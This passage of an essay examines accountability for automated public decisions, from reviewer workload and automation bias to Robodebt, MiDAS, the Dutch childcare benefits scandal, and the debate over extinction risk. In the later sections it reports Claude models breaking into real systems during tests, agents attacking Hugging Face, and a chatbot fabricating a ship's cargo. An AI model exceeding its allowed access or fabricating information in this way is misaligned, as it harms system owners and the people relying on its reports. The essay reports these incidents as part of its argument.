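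The outcome now depends on the reviewers. If the agency has 10 million claimants, the model produces 585,000 flags. Fifty reviewers working 1,500 hours a year each would have 7.7 minutes per flag. In that time, a reviewer has to open the file, compare the claimant's income with the tax record, read any medical evidence and decide whether to accuse someone of a crime. Spending an hour on each flag would take 390 reviewers. Green told the Financial Times that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts also have many cases and are "on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

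Reviewers also see only the cases sent to them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on checking AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not just on how competent the reviewers are. In the fraud example, nobody looks at the files of fraudsters the model missed, so the agency loses money. In a system that looks for children at risk, the missed cases would include the children who most needed a visit.

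### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on a dull but realistic task. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the researchers presented as an AI's reading of the table, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of garbled numbers and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

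A wrongful fraud flag is probably an error of that last kind, since the data may be accurate but the inference mistaken. If reviewers cleared 82 percent of the wrong flags in the table above, about 8,900 honest people would remain under suspicion. If they cleared only 31 percent, more than 34,000 would. These figures are illustrative, because trained investigators might do much better than online workers reading about emissions, or worse if they had only 7.7 minutes.

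Beck and colleagues also found that a bonus for the best performers made no consistent difference, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. They required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer of the AI's figures, whether wrong or correct, so overall accuracy barely changed. An agency that makes reviewers justify only their disagreements therefore gives them a reason to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and having them form their own view before they see the AI's output.

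Professionals miss errors too, even obvious ones. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which answers were right and wrong, so they could count up the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI system. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair one if it was attributed to a colleague, and that gap was 22 percent larger if it was attributed to AI. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

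The extra error was only about 0.3 of a point, in an exercise that affected no real student. It is still worrying, because these teachers deferred to the AI only when it was too harsh, and a wrongful fraud flag is also a harsh mistake.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether reviewers would resist an AI that discriminates. They asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those participants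 still followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's.

The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. So an agency's instructions and incentives may matter as much as the reviewer's alertness.

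Studies differ on how far people defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies among the nine that also did this found much weaker effects. Many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70 percent of the time, and several other studies in which people often overrode AI.

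Frequent overriding is reassuring only if people override the right cases. In one study in the same review, judges gave Black convicts longer sentences, a pattern suggesting that bias may have led them to depart from the advice. But the judges who performed best in another comparison seemed to draw on details in the case reports, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that good human judgement can make up for some of a system's opacity. They describe a guard whose software flags a man as a threat. The guard does not need to know how the software works, because the video shows that the man is unarmed.

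The guard has evidence that does not come from the machine and time to examine it. Fraud reviewers could have both if the agency paid for them. When they have neither, their approval mainly changes who gets blamed. After a faulty face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green argues that cases like this show how oversight policies shift responsibility from the people who buy and sell an algorithm to the frontline staff who use it. The caseworker then has to answer for a decision she had very little control over.

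### Explanation without a say

Suppose the agency's reviewers have time, its supplier opens the model to inspection, and each refusal comes with a true and complete explanation. The philosopher John Danaher's work suggests that something might still be missing.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in public decisions, not a seizure of power by machines. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions turn out well.

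Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchenware. The workers know the system is meant to be efficient, but they cannot find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that citizens could end up in the same position with their government. He argues that knowing a system's general purpose would not be enough, because a state that coerces people owes them the chance to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code.

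He does not think human review is enough either. Some systems are too complex to review, and citizens and judges would depend on specialists to interpret the rest. This would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, which political philosophers call epistocracy. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to interpret official decisions, but most people would have to trust whoever built the assistant.

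A person can understand an automated decision without having any say in the rules behind it. Suppose an agency correctly tells a claimant that she lost points for moving three times in two years. She understands this, but she moved to escape a violent partner and thinks that moving should not count against anybody. A tribunal can check whether she moved three times, but it may have no power to decide whether moves belong in the score, which is what she wants to dispute. Better explanations do not give her a way to dispute it, even if they help the officials. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) bases the claim in its title on an experiment on parole decisions, in which the explanations went to the people deciding rather than to the prisoners. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) instead tests oversight by the position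 of the person being judged, who needs room to "understand, question, and reshape" such decisions.

Few people had much say in government decisions even before AI. Andrew Sorota, who works on democratic innovation, writes in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that political institutions already run on a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and officials make the daily decisions. He thinks this habit has prepared people to defer to AI as well. One could also conclude that automation takes away little that people had. Danaher concedes that governments already rely on experts whose reasoning the public cannot follow, but he thinks this compromise should be improved rather than deepened.

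Automating a decision can make the rule behind it harder for legislators to find and remove. A legislator can read a written regulation that penalises people for moving house and propose to delete the line. If the penalty is instead in a model's parameters, the legislator must first learn that it exists. Deleting it then means retraining the model and testing whether the penalty has returned through a related pattern, such as the number of landlords a person has had. A legislature can still govern such a system, but it needs technical staff and access that many legislatures lack.

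A right to appeal may not be enough to win the trust of the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly, and the study behind that finding recommends including vulnerable groups in the design of these systems. That would give claimants an earlier say, though it would take time and money. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, and he acknowledges that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss. A claimant who needs her rent money may prefer a correct payment in two days to a place on a design panel, and Danaher does not settle how much accuracy or speed the public should give up for a greater say.

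## What happened when ordinary decisions were automated?

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have each had a failure like those of the imaginary benefits agency, and official inquiries and courts have spent years establishing what went wrong. The systems ranged from simple arithmetic to a model that learned from past cases. There is less evidence about health insurers and language models, and a larger share of it comes from journalists and lawsuits.

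### Two systems that ran on simple rules

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The scheme used no AI. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year.

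Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The scheme averages this over 26 fortnights and calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. It sends her a debt notice, and she has to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

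The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

People could find the flaw in the Robodebt scheme without inspecting any software. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. A tribunal had also rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings on benefits, so a ruling in one person's favour did little to help others. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish the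 important ones.

Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, found that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal all existed to catch this kind of failure, and in her view none of them had hindered the scheme.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month a court found a debt of this kind unlawful. Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in June 2020, and a class action was settled that year in a deal worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 a later government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Holmes referred individuals for civil action and criminal prosecution in a sealed chapter. She also asked parliament to make clear that the public service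 commissioner could investigate former heads of agencies, so that they could not escape scrutiny by leaving their jobs.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar calculation. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, averaged a person's pay over a quarter and assigned the same amount to every week, according to a court opinion on vLex. Like Robodebt, MiDAS told people that they owed money, but it also accused them of fraud.

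In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS decided that claimants had committed fraud, and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS ran on logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. When an employer's wage record did not match a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded that she had deliberately deceived the state. It also found fraud whenever she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she had said elsewhere on the form that she had not meant to mislead anyone. The program could not judge whether she intended to deceive, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

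MiDAS then billed the claimant for repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. If she did not pay, the system intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency took part of her wages. Some questionnaires went to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo missed hers, and the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

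According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, even though he had been entitled to his benefits. He appealed promptly, but the agency took his tax refund the following June while his case was still unresolved. In September 2015, three weeks after he sued, it declared its own findings "null and void".

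The court record in *Cahoo* illustrates the problem of many hands. The agency wrote the logic trees, and Fast Enterprises, a software company, programmed them. CSG, a consulting firm, managed the project and advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh on claimants. CSG suggested removing questionnaire answers that let people explain an overpayment as a mistake, though it also told the agency to make the questionnaire clearer and to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. Yet the agency's new questionnaire did not warn people that failing to respond would count as fraud.

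Michigan had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and an auditor said the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Press reports usually give MiDAS an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, which found that 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). A fuller review covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings made by the computer alone and 44 percent of those an investigator had also handled, or about 70 percent overall (State of Michigan, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes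 review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money, but not intentionally. So MiDAS was better at finding overpayments than the 93 percent suggests, but the huge penalties depended on intent, which it often got wrong.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after almost two years. Claimants' lawyers had discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that nearly 40,000 people received refunds totalling more than $20.8 million.

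Compensation for the damage took much longer. In 2022 the state's supreme court decided four to three that people could sue Michigan for violating their constitutional rights, and in January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement. It covered only people who had lost wages or other property on or after 9 March 2015, because people with earlier losses had missed a six-month deadline. About 8,100 people were listed as eligible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The agency's supervisors did not have to pay, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

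### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used a machine-learning model to give each new application for childcare benefit a risk score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model learned from past applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had chosen them. The tax office also treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

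A high score brought a parent to an official's attention, but the law and the tax office's policy determined what happened next. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the childcare costs. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted that even a small shortfall could require a parent to repay everything.

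Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes Gerda, a mother whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. When she and her partner fell behind, fines raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000. Their two daughters, both under 11, went into care.

The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. A lawyer for some of them, a few journalists and two persistent members of parliament did most to expose this, and the national ombudsman criticised the office in 2017. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned a month later. Rutte's party again won the most seats in the election that March, and he stayed on as prime minister. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, but in 2024 victims were still complaining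 about slow redress.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined how this happened in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024). It found that the state's use of data to look for fraud violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, but it blamed all three branches of government. Parliament passed poor laws and did not repair them. Ministers cut budgets on the assumption that nobody would suffer. Agencies counted on recovered benefits to fund their fraud work, which gave them a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". The courts knew about the devastating results and let them continue. The inquiry concluded that these patterns were still in place.

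### Health insurers and the length of a hospital stay

Private companies also make decisions of this kind. In the United States, millions of older people receive Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers, which can refuse to authorise care before it happens. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a model called nH Predict, which compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how many days of nursing home care she will need after leaving hospital.

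In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the estimate from a model called nH Predict. That November, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after a few weeks, and his family paid for his care for about a year, until he died. The families allege that patients who appealed such refusals won more than 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict only guides carers and families and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without finding that the allegations are true.

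*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the insurer was automating more of its process. The figures do not separate the effect of the model from that of stricter instructions to staff.

Appeals are a weak check on such refusals. KFF, a health policy research group, found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 percent of refusals by these Medicare insurers, and that 81.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the share of mistakes among all refusals may be lower. But insurers have little financial reason to refuse less often when nearly nine in ten refusals are never appealed.

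### Language models in government work

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to their sources, as summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the military planned to intercept the ship, armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. Then an analyst at a special operations command found that AI had produced the report; a chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo.

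One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The account comes from anonymous officials, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the account is accurate, human review worked, though very late. The officials also said different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards. The public learned of the episode months later, and only because people talked to reporters.

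A less dramatic Australian case involved a review meant to hold an automated system to account. The employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's report, published in 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the court case that had ended Robodebt. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and repaid part of its fee. The errors do not seem to have cost any jobseeker money, but the department needs a review with real sources to judge whether its automated penalties are lawful.

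### How much of the harm came from AI?

None of the harm in Robodebt came from AI, if AI means software that learns or reasons. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but far more slowly. A Senate committee heard in 2017 that the department had gone from about 20,000 of these checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week, so automation accounts for much of the scale of the harm. But people who wanted the savings decided to treat an average as proof of debt, and to keep doing so after lawyers and tribunals had objected.

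Figures from Michigan's review suggest that taking people out of the process caused about a third of the false findings, and that the rest would have happened anyway. If the agency had reversed the computer's own findings at the same 44 percent rate as cases an investigator handled, it would have reversed about 17,700 of them instead of 34,200. The difference of some 16,500 is a little over a third of all the reversals in the review. The estimate is crude, because the agency may have sent its investigators a different kind of case. Staff could also apply the same logic trees as the computer, so they would make the same mistakes when they had to follow a bad rule.

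In the Dutch case, it is harder to separate the harm caused by the model from the harm caused by officials and the law. The model influenced whom the tax office investigated, and its use of nationality was discriminatory. But many of the worst-treated parents came under suspicion because staff investigated whole childcare agencies and suspected every parent who used them. A parent whom the model selected would also have suffered far less if the law had required her to repay only what she owed, though her selection would still have been unfair. BTW Media warns against looking for a single technical cause, which seems right.

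Blaming AI can also draw attention away from ordinary failures. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children, during a war in which the military reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time. Investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Neither was a model error, though selecting thousands of targets so quickly may still have left people with less time to find the note.

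The welfare cases support the concern about accountability more strongly than a concern about AI. Officials could read every rule in Robodebt and MiDAS, so technical opacity played no part in either failure. Secrecy, poor notice to the people affected and a desire for savings were enough to keep both systems running for years. A learning model could make such failures harder to find, but governments have hidden them even in quite simple systems.

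### When algorithms do better than officials

Parliaments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so the cases above cannot show how automated decisions usually turn out. A fairer test compares algorithms with the officials they would replace, and the best-known comparison of this kind is about bail decisions.

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether the defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges, who receive cases more or less at random but vary in how many people they release. They started with the defendants whom lenient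 judges had released, had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the algorithm's results with that judge's.

In the simulation, the algorithm could cut pretrial crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. It could instead jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do either while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. They released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of that released group failed to return to court.

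Estimates of these gains assume that the algorithm decides, but in practice judges receive its prediction as advice. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines Kentucky's requirement that judges consider risk scores. Judges released somewhat more people at first but gradually returned towards their old habits, and the state did not see the large benefits that simulations had predicted. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that about 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

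Not every algorithm makes better decisions than a judge, however. Using a randomised trial in Wisconsin, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges a risk score did not significantly improve their decisions on cash bail, and that letting the score decide alone would generally have made those decisions worse (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, 2024). The score was a simple points system rather than a model like Kleinberg's, which may explain part of the difference.

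Results in child protection have been similarly mixed. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a machine-learning system to help screen reports of neglect, which Santoro cites as an example of delegated authority. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had followed the scores alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children 20 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Staff, who could depart from the scores, reduced the gap to 9 points. In an experiment elsewhere, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave a similar tool to some child protection workers. Fewer of the children in those workers' cases later went to hospital with injuries.

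A careful government therefore has good reason to try algorithms in some decisions, especially where officials are inconsistent and the outcome is easy to measure, such as whether a defendant returns to court. It is harder to measure whether a claimant meant to deceive the state, and MiDAS would have had no reliable record of intention to learn from even if its designers had used machine learning. Michigan and Australia also didn't run a comparison like the bail researchers', although either could have tested its system on a few hundred old cases before sending out any demands.

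### How long correction took, and what it could not undo

| Case | Technology | How long the practice lasted | What remained to be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging of income | More than 4 years | Government agreed to further compensation in 2025 |
| MiDAS | Fixed if-then rules | Nearly 2 years | Judge approved settlement in January 2024 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learning model, manual checks and harsh law | About 7 years | Victims still waiting for redress in 2024 |
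| Report on Chinese ship | Chatbot | Stopped before anyone boarded the ship | Public learned of it months later |

Incentives probably mattered more than the complexity of the technology in how long it took to stop these practices. Robodebt was the simplest of the four and lasted more than twice as long as MiDAS. Boarding the wrong ship could have started a war and killed the people who carried out the order, so the military had a strong reason to check. In the welfare cases, the agencies' mistakes brought in money at the claimants' expense, and it took lawsuits, journalists and a few stubborn politicians to change that.

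Redress took even longer. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in 2015, but the people it had accused waited more than eight years for a judge to approve compensation. By then some had gone bankrupt or lost homes that a refund could not restore, and Carr reports that many were still failing credit checks.

Other losses were worse. Mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Robodebt commission. In the Netherlands, courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the benefits scandal. That figure includes children taken into care for any reason, so some of the removals might have happened anyway. Of the 722 families who had asked for help by early 2024, 30 had won longer visits, and in 23 cases the children were living at home again.

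## Why do some argue that unaccountable decisions are the more urgent danger?

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal have already happened, whereas no known incident has left people permanently unable to stop an AI system. Many critics of the AI industry consider that reason enough to put accountability first. They also make four less obvious arguments, about what politics can fix, who gains from warnings of catastrophe, who decides what companies build, and what happens to people who get used to obeying machines.

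### Rejecting the risk and ranking it lower

Critics who put accountability first disagree about existential risk. Some reject it, including Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she says she keeps telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she tells them they are asking the wrong person, because she thinks the people who predict such machines should have to prove their claim. The writer Kenan Malik also rejects the risk. His *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024) argues that AI's problems are "not existential, but social", because the models of the time predicted the next word in a sequence and understood very little of the world. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the extinction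 thesis an ideological distraction.

Others accept the risk but rank it lower. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, published their position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in September 2025. Sorota thinks it "entirely possible" that future systems could become hazardous to humanity. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen says he is less worried about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others.

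Two of the best-known critics fall somewhere in between. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, says the proposals he set out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a WIRED article of November 2026, according to the institute's *Press* page. Her complaint is about the evidence, since an unsubstantiated claim can still be true.

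New evidence affects these positions differently. Malik rejected the risk based on a description of chatbots in March 2024, which has little bearing on the agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later. Müller and Spielkamp can accept everything that happened in 2026 and keep their ranking, as long as their case for accountability is strong enough by itself.

Many people do not choose between the two dangers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, told Wright that the most pressing risks were "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction" (*America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?*, 2026).

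### Present harm and predicted harm

The simplest argument is that AI systems already harm large numbers of people, while superintelligence may never be built. Its proponents conclude that governments should deal with unaccountable systems first, because when attention and money are limited, people who are suffering now should come before people who might suffer later.

O'Sullivan makes this argument most forcefully. He describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices calculate workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and software fires people who fall behind. He also describes hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in the Global South, who look at violence and sexual abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it out.

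People who fear extinction often reply with an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Even without counting future generations, a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people works out at 80 million deaths on average, far more harm than any benefits scandal has caused.

Müller and Spielkamp have two objections to this. The first is that the 1 percent comes from experts' personal judgement about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency. If the true chance were one in ten million, the same multiplication would give 800 deaths, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. The second is that a state that violates a claimant's rights cannot excuse itself by pointing to larger benefits elsewhere.

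The objection about false precision is fair, but it does not show that the probability is low. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 1 percent or one in ten million, it would be odd to plan as though it were zero. Governments stockpile vaccines against pandemics that have not begun. Urgency also depends on how long preparations take, so someone who expects safety research to take ten years has a reason to start before the danger is visible.

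The contrast between actual and theoretical harm has also weakened since O'Sullivan wrote, although an irreversible loss of control is still a prediction. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The company first attributed these mainly to its own operations. In September, after finding a fourth, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents", and that better security may be the most attainable place to start. On his account, poorly controlled agents are already a problem.

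### Do the predicted dates keep slipping?

O'Sullivan also distrusts that prediction because forecasts of human-level AI have stayed surprisingly stable at five to twenty years away. Since the mid-twentieth century, he says, researchers have promised it in a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving back. He thinks this moving window suits companies because it is near enough to justify huge investment and far enough away to put off any accountability.

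He is right about the history, and AlgorithmWatch's paper adds a recent example. It reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI could achieve human-level AI in 2025, which had not happened by the end of that year.

His claim fits the latest evidence less well. If the predicted date were still moving back, it should stay about as far off as before. But Miotti (2025) reported in *The AI Ban We Need* that many experts expected superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, within five years. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast earlier. AI capabilities have also grown a great deal since early 2025, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

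Forecasters could still be fooling themselves. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. After a run of setbacks for the field, they remained deeply committed to their cause. A sceptic might reasonably wonder what evidence would have changed their minds, although the incidents of 2026 later favoured their view.

Seventy years of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust any particular date for superintelligence, but not to assume it will never arrive, since a forecast that was wrong many times can eventually be right. The argument from present harm doesn't depend on that assumption, because Amazon's software would be just as hard on its warehouse workers if superintelligence arrived next year.

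### Harms that ordinary politics can reduce

Even if both dangers were equally serious, it might make sense to start with accountability, because effort should go where it is most likely to work. Legislatures, courts and unions have long experience of restraining employers and officials, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

O'Sullivan calls the present harms "good old-fashioned political challenges". Unions have already negotiated clauses on management by algorithm and pressed for the right to audit workplace software. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it tested the safeguards meant to stop chatbots spreading misinformation and found that they failed to recognise and protect regional candidates effectively.

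Khlaaf makes a similar argument about safety. She points out that risk assessment is an established field with rigorous standards and methods, which AI companies could use instead of speculating about extinction. Her colleague Boyan Milanov told the New York Times in October 2026 that companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols.

Known political means are often slow. In August 2026, prosecutors from 47 US states announced a settlement in which Meta will pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over accusations that it deliberately designed products that were addictive and harmful to children. In Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It’s Too Late* (2026), Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, called this the least the company could do and said that the public cannot rely on fines and lawsuits after the harm is done. Australia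 and the Netherlands already had tribunals and ombudsmen but lacked the will to use them.

Known means are available against future harms as well as present ones. Engineers know how to isolate a test system and restrict what it can reach, and OpenAI has shown that a company can halt its own training. Political means are available too. Miotti wants countries to ban superintelligence, and compares this with the way they came together to stop the growth of the ozone hole. Governments could adopt a ban before anyone solves alignment, though they might find it very hard to enforce. O'Sullivan himself suggests international limits on the most dangerous research.

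Systems that are already more capable than the people supervising them are different. Security methods were developed against human attackers, who can't work around the clock as AI agents can. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 agents working together will eventually "figure out a way". Dinaburg admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. The argument is therefore a good reason to use proven tools on both problems now, but the lack of a proven tool for the harder problem could equally be a reason to spend more on it.

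### Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

The companies that build the most powerful AI also warn that it might destroy humanity. Critics find this suspicious, and Gebru is the most outspoken of them. She argues that such warnings make companies look uniquely powerful and uniquely fit to handle what they are making, and that lawmakers who accept this picture will let the companies shape their own rules. She concludes that the warnings make the industry less accountable, and that the public should look at what companies do and hold them liable for it.

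Gebru told Duran that she hears a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone stops them. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her saying that executives lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws". Gebru calls this regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains enough influence over its regulation to make the rules serve it rather than the public.

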